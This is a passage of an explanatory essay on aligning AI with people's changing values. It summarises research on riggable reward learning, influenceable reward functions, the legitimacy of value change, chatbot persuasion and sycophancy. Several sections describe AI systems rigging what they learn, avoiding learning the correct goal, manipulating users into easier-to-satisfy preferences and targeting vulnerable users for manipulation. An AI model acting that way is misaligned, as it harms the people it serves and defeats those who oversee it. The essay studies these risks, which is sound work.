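Some researchers want AI to learn how moral standards change, hoping that an AI that understands how earlier moral blind spots disappeared would be less likely to preserve ours. *ProgressGym* (2024), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, provides nine centuries of historical writing and 18 language models that represent the outlooks of different periods. Researchers can use them to test whether an AI keeps up with changing values, predicts the next change, and copes with the influence that human and AI values have on each other. But historical writing overrepresents people who could write and publish, and it records changes without showing which were improvements, so people have to judge that by their current standards.

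*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies moral change with equations and simulated people. Each person has values $V$, and their assistant has a model $M$ of those values. Society's circumstances favour certain values, $E$, which shift over time. At each step, $M$ moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards $V$. The person's values move a fraction $w$ of the way towards $E$ as the person learns from experience, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $M$ as the person relies on the assistant. Neighbours and random exploration also affect $V$.

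Without neighbours or random exploration, and with $E$ moving at a steady speed $v$, these equations imply that the person's values settle at a distance behind $E$ of

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

If $v$ is 0.01 and $w$ is 0.1, a person with no assistant stays 0.1 behind. An assistant with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, which is influential but slow to update, increases the gap to 0.5. If it updated ten times as fast, the gap would be only 0.14.

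Tomašev and colleagues conclude that strong but non-adaptive alignment can lock people into outdated values, and that adaptive alignment would reduce this risk. They also describe "trust traps", in which a person keeps relying on an assistant because it agrees with them, while both fall further behind changes in the person's circumstances. These results come from a simplified model, so the size of the effects among real people is unknown.

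In the model, people are also better off the closer their values are to those their circumstances favour. Tomašev and colleagues say they intend no ethical claim by this, and that resisting society can be a moral necessity. If a country began to reward cruelty towards a minority, people who stayed kind would be lagging behind according to the model, but a slow assistant that helped them stay kind would be doing some good.

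## When the learner influences the values it learns

An AI that keeps learning from Ines can also change what it learns from her. Suppose it has to give her what she wants at 50, and she would be easier to satisfy if she wanted less. If the AI relies on what she tells it each morning, it can succeed by talking her out of her hopes for the school. This would not help an AI that relies on the scan from when she was 20, because nothing it does now can alter the scan.

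This is the best argument for a snapshot, and it holds even if the scan doesn't contain her later aims. Someone can accept everything Flint says about missing information and still prefer an outdated record to a corrupted one. Similarly, a judge might trust a statement a witness signed on the day of a robbery more than the witness's account after a month of living with the suspect.

However, the scan protects Ines only from later influence. If she spent her teens using recommender systems and chatbots, their effects on her are already in the record.

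### Learning that can be rigged

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study machines that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Following an example of Bostrom's, they imagine a machine that has to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope. If the message was written an hour ago, the machine can't change it. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will say in an hour, the machine can write its own reward. Similarly, a machine learning Ines's values can't change the scan already taken of her, but it can influence the answers she gives tomorrow morning.

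In their mathematics, a learning process takes the complete history of what the machine did and observed, $h$, and gives a probability for each possible reward function $R$. The process is uninfluenceable if the history serves only as evidence about facts outside the machine's control:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h),$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the ways the world might be. $P(R \mid \mu)$ says which reward function is right in each possible world, and the machine cannot affect it. $P(\mu \mid h)$ is the machine's estimate of which world it is in. An assistance game meets this condition as long as the person's reward function stays the same.

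A process is unriggable if the machine's actions cannot change the reward function it ends up with on average. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the machine can still influence some unriggable processes.

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. The child will get a reward of 10 if the answer is banker, but only 1 if it is doctor. Whether the child can rig the process depends on what the parents would say.

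| What the parents would say | Kind of process | What the child controls |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either career equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Nothing, since either parent reveals the same fact |
| Either career, each parent independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Whose answer counts, without favouring a career |
| Banker from the mother, doctor from the father | Riggable | The goal itself |

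In the last case, the child will ask the mother. The child would still ask her if doing so took away 1 point whichever career is right, because 9 is still more than 1. The child then accepts a loss by both standards to get the easier one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads a machine to choose something that is certain to be worse by every goal it might learn.

But unriggable processes also have problems. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether a machine plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the machine can swap the goals assigned to the two results, so that it will aim for its opponent to win. The chance that its goal will be for white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The machine will still swap the goals, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

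A learner can also avoid finding out which goal is correct. Armstrong and colleagues simulated the child as a robot on a small grid, with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. When both parents would have said "doctor", the robot learned not to ask either of them. Without asking, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it went for the money and gave itself a score of 4.9. Its score under the correct goal was −0.1. An AI that had been arranging a legal career for Ines might similarly score highest by its own measure if it never asked whether she still wanted one.

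The paper proposes a third envelope. With this one, the machine should maximise the reward that *would* have been written in an hour's time if nobody had switched it on. It can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been written. For Ines, the AI should serve the aims she would have by now if it had never existed, which allows for her aims to develop over time.

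It works well over an hour but could go badly wrong over thirty years. Without the AI, Ines might have married someone else and had different children, or none. The AI would then be serving that hypothetical Ines at the expense of the real one. It would also have to ignore whatever Ines learned with its help, even if she was right.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it is running. Designers who want full protection from rigging therefore have to settle a great deal in advance. This is a serious drawback, since people may need to correct the AI if its designers misunderstood something. But if Ines can correct the AI at 50, it may have a reason to influence which corrections she makes.

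### Whose values should judge the result

The snapshot is one possible standard for an AI that can change people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight standards. In its model, a person's cognitive state, $\theta$, includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, so the same person may score the same event differently at different times. The AI's actions affect the outside world and can also change $\theta$.

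Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can leave him alone, which he scores at 10, or show him conspiracy theories, which he scores at −100. But seeing them turns him into a believer, who then scores further conspiracy theories at 100. Suppose the AI maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20 and converting him earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 and converting him earns 100. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

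Making the AI more short-sighted would save Bob, but it can cause other kinds of harm. For example, clickbait gets an immediate click but later makes people distrust the site. An AI has to look more than one step ahead to take that distrust into account, so a short-sighted one will choose the clickbait.

The eight standards differ in whose evaluation counts.

| Standard | Who judges what the AI does | Main weakness |
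|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores objections from before the change |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can hold people to their old values |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the AI | Gives no credit to values the AI helped to improve |
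| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if their values develop as they would have without the AI | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | Misses later harm |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, all of whom must find the AI at least as good as its absence | Often permits only inaction |

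Carroll and colleagues argue that current methods already resemble some of these. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come closest to real-time reward. The usual way of training chatbots resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, and by then it may have flattered or misled them. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is an example of privileged reward.

A snapshot corresponds to initial reward. An AI that follows it can still have reason to change the person, even though it keeps scoring outcomes by the person's original values. If someone took the snapshot after Bob became a believer, the AI would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he stopped believing them by chance, it would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would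 hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his initial values will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then scores every day at −10.

So the AI can't alter the scan of Ines, but it can still influence Ines herself. An AI whose goal is for her to become a judge has a reason to keep her away from the headteacher, or to revive her interest in the law if she loses it. Taking a new scan every few years wouldn't necessarily help, because each one would include the effects of anything the AI had done to her since the last.

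Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight standards either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical, and conclude that there may be no straightforward solution. Their evidence is a set of small invented cases, which prove that a standard can fail but don't measure how often it would. Several of the standards also need a definition of "without the AI", which is hard to give for a system people use every day. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, since people regularly manage, without a theory, to help friends whose preferences are changing.

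### The same scores for manipulation and education

Suppose Ines at 40 spends most evenings with friends in the village, which scores 6 out of 10 by her present values. An AI companion could flatter her and dwell on her friends' faults until she would rather spend every evening talking to it. Those evenings would score 10 by her new values and 1 by her old ones.

| How the AI scores the result | It leaves her values alone | It changes them | What it chooses |
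|---|---|---|---|
| By a snapshot of her at 40 | 6 | 1 | To leave them alone |
| By the values she has afterwards | 6 | 10 | To change them |

If a failed attempt would annoy her and lower the score to 4, the AI that uses her current values would still get a higher expected score by trying whenever its chance of success was more than one in three. At exactly one in three, the expected score is 10/3 + 8/3 = 6, the same as for leaving her alone.

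The snapshot gives the right answer in this case. But suppose instead that Ines asks the AI to teach her about string quartets. A year of evenings with quartets scores 1 by her present tastes, because quartets bore her, and 10 by the tastes she would have at the end. These numbers match those in the table, so the AI with the snapshot refuses to teach her, and the other AI teaches her as readily as it would turn her against her friends.

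No rule that uses only these scores can permit the lessons and forbid the flattery. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by comparing Bob with Diana, who is tired and on the sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want to do until she has started. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob, though the two cases are mathematically identical.

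One could reasonably object that the 1 is too low for the lessons, since Ines welcomes them. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate such cases. But the extra points would reflect her attitude to the change itself, not just how she would spend her evenings. Someone has to discover that attitude and decide how much it should count. The AI might also have created the attitude, for example by persuading her that people who rely on their friends are weak.

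### Tests of legitimate change

If we can't tell education from manipulation by the scores, a test has to take into account how the change came about. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that some changes in people's values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI is increasingly able to cause both. In her essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. An AI that follows an old scan may sometimes avoid causing illegitimate changes, but it is likely to prevent legitimate ones.

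Ammann thinks the legitimacy of a value change depends on the process, not on whether the new values are good. She suggests asking how much the person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Ines chose the music lessons and can give them up, but she didn't choose to turn against her friends, and the further that process goes, the less likely she is to notice it. A recommender system that fills her evenings with videos about quartets until she is obsessed would fall in between. It doesn't force her to watch, but she never set out to love quartets, and the company that runs it profits from her attention.

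This test fits most ordinary judgements, but it works poorly for changes that nobody can stop halfway. One of Ammann's readers compares them to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. Becoming a parent is such a change, and few people would call it illegitimate. Ammann accepts that her test would also rule out some good changes, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button, if people could not back out, but she thinks giving up the test would risk much worse.

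Another difficulty is that an AI can influence whether people use their freedom to stop. It could show Ines a stop button every evening and be so charming that she never pressed it. She would still have the option, so anyone applying the test would also need to know whether her wish to continue was her own.

Another reader tries a physical test, under which a change is illegitimate if something enters a person's body and rearranges what is inside. By this test, changes caused by heroin or an iron rod through the skull are illegitimate, but so, it seems, are those caused by antidepressants. Flattery would pass because it consists only of words. The reader then considers whether taking a drug voluntarily makes the change legitimate, and points out that someone may take one without knowing what it will do to them.

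*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much and how fast a system may change a person's preferences. Designers would compare how the preferences develop with the AI to how they develop under a baseline, and set a maximum for the total difference and for each step. For education, the baseline might be a human tutor. An AI teacher could then change Ines's taste in music about as much as a good teacher would, but it couldn't make her give up her friends in a week.

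Such limits would prevent the most dramatic cases and are easier to check than motives. But the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is good. Scrooge changed enormously in one night, and most readers are glad. A patient manipulator could stay under the limit at every step, and a small shift in the same direction among millions of users could decide an election.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) recommends safeguards that become stricter as a system's influence on preferences grows. People should endorse the change on reflection and be able to contest it, and the change should be reversible. The system should disclose what it is doing, and someone should measure well-being independently. Each safeguard helps in some cases. For example, if Ines says she is happier without her friends but sleeps badly and has stopped leaving the house, the independent measure gives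 reason to doubt her report.

Endorsement alone can't be enough, since cult members endorse the cult. Disclosure may also help less than hoped, since research has found that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. Requiring reversibility would rule out many of the most valuable changes. For example, someone who has learned to follow a quartet can't easily go back to being bored by it.

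*Who's in Charge?* (2026) sets out criteria for judging from transcripts of real conversations whether a chatbot has distorted a user's values. It excludes cases in which users think over what the chatbot said and feel that their new view is authentically theirs, and cases in which the chatbot helps people articulate values they already had. These exceptions seem right for most conversations. But someone whose values a chatbot had thoroughly changed would also feel that the new ones were authentic, so the method is likely to miss the most successful manipulation.

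Along with these tests, it may help to ask whether the change depended on what the newly valued thing is like. Ines would probably have lost interest in the quartets if they had been badly played, but the flattery would have worked on her however good her friends were. An AI could fake this evidence too, by showing her only her friends' worst moments, so the test is much more reliable if Ines has sources of information the AI doesn't control.

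In a survey reported in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions or feared bias. An AI can respect this preference by not arguing for any position, but it will still affect people through what it does and doesn't mention.

### How much AI systems change people's views

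Recommender systems have had the most time to influence people, but experiments on their influence have given mixed results. Before the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues replaced the usual feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with posts in chronological order. After three months, the users had seen quite different material, but their political attitudes had not measurably changed. However, the participants had already used the algorithmic feeds for years, so the experiment measured only the effect of turning the algorithm off.

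In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and off over seven weeks. Users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards more conservative opinions on several current issues. Those who switched the other way didn't move back. This seems to be partly because the algorithm had led people to follow activist accounts, which they kept following after it was off. Removing an influence may therefore not reverse its effects.

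Conversation with a chatbot can change opinions much faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first released in June 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. In the first two studies, AI moved their ratings by about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8 points. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

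The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

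In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers had to work by text, which may not suit them as well as talking in person.

Most of this influence faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but someone like Ines might talk to her AI every day for years.

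Other studies also suggest that chatbots persuade people largely by giving them information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which chatbots persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. One study found a significant advantage in tailoring messages to a particular person, while another found only a small one. These results are somewhat reassuring about a single conversation with a stranger, but an AI that had known Ines for years would have far more information about her to use in tailoring its messages.

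### When influence feeds back into learning

Persuasion becomes rigging when the system also learns from the people it has persuaded. Developers often train chatbots on users' ratings, which rewards a chatbot for making people like its answers more, even if the answers are bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and later said a new training signal based on users' ratings had probably contributed.

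*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) shows why ratings might not correct such a fault. People discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, but they rated its answers more highly and were keener to use it again. If Ines quarrelled with a friend and asked such a chatbot for advice, she might rate the advice highly even if it led her to lose the friend.

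Training can also teach a model to choose whom to manipulate. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Such users may be harder to identify among real people, but the result suggests that average satisfaction could be high even if a few people were seriously harmed.

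A learner can shape its evidence without any such training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that rewording the question could make people's stated preferences fit the learner's assumed model of preferences more closely. With one of the two models they tested, the learner then recovered a better reward function. This was benign because the researchers wanted people to express a known goal in a form the learner could use. But the same method could make people's answers fit a mistaken model, and the better fit would then look like evidence that the model was right.

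Influence can also pass from one generation of models to the next. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites evidence that people's language is becoming more like that of the models they use. New models learn partly from what people write, which may increasingly reflect the effects of earlier models. The same paper calls the power of AI agents to reshape human preferences "only poorly understood".

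### Changed opinions and changed values

Most of these experiments measured opinions, which can change while a person's values stay the same. Suppose an AI tells Ines that children learn more in larger schools, and she stops opposing a plan to merge her school with another. She still wants what is best for the children, so she would probably oppose the merger again if she learned the claim was false. If she had instead come to care more about the prestige of running a large school than about the children, correcting the claim would make little difference.

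The persuasion experiments look more like the first kind of change, since much of the persuasion came from factual claims. The donations are similar, because most people already care about children in danger and the AI gave them facts about what a donation could do. The experiment on X changed people's opinions about particular issues, but did not significantly change their party loyalties or their feelings about the other side. There is good evidence that AI systems can change people's opinions, but much less evidence that they change the standards people live by.

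This may be partly because nobody has looked for long enough. Most changes in values took years to show up in the Dutch and German panels, and chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022. Opinions can also lead to changes in values. If Ines supported the merger, took a job in the new school's management and spent ten years among people who admired growth, she might come to admire it too.

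However, an AI can rig what it learns about people's values without changing those values. It learns from what people say and do, which also depend on their beliefs and moods. If an AI that relied on Ines's requests convinced her that the village could never afford a new classroom, she would stop asking for one, and the AI would conclude that she no longer wanted it.
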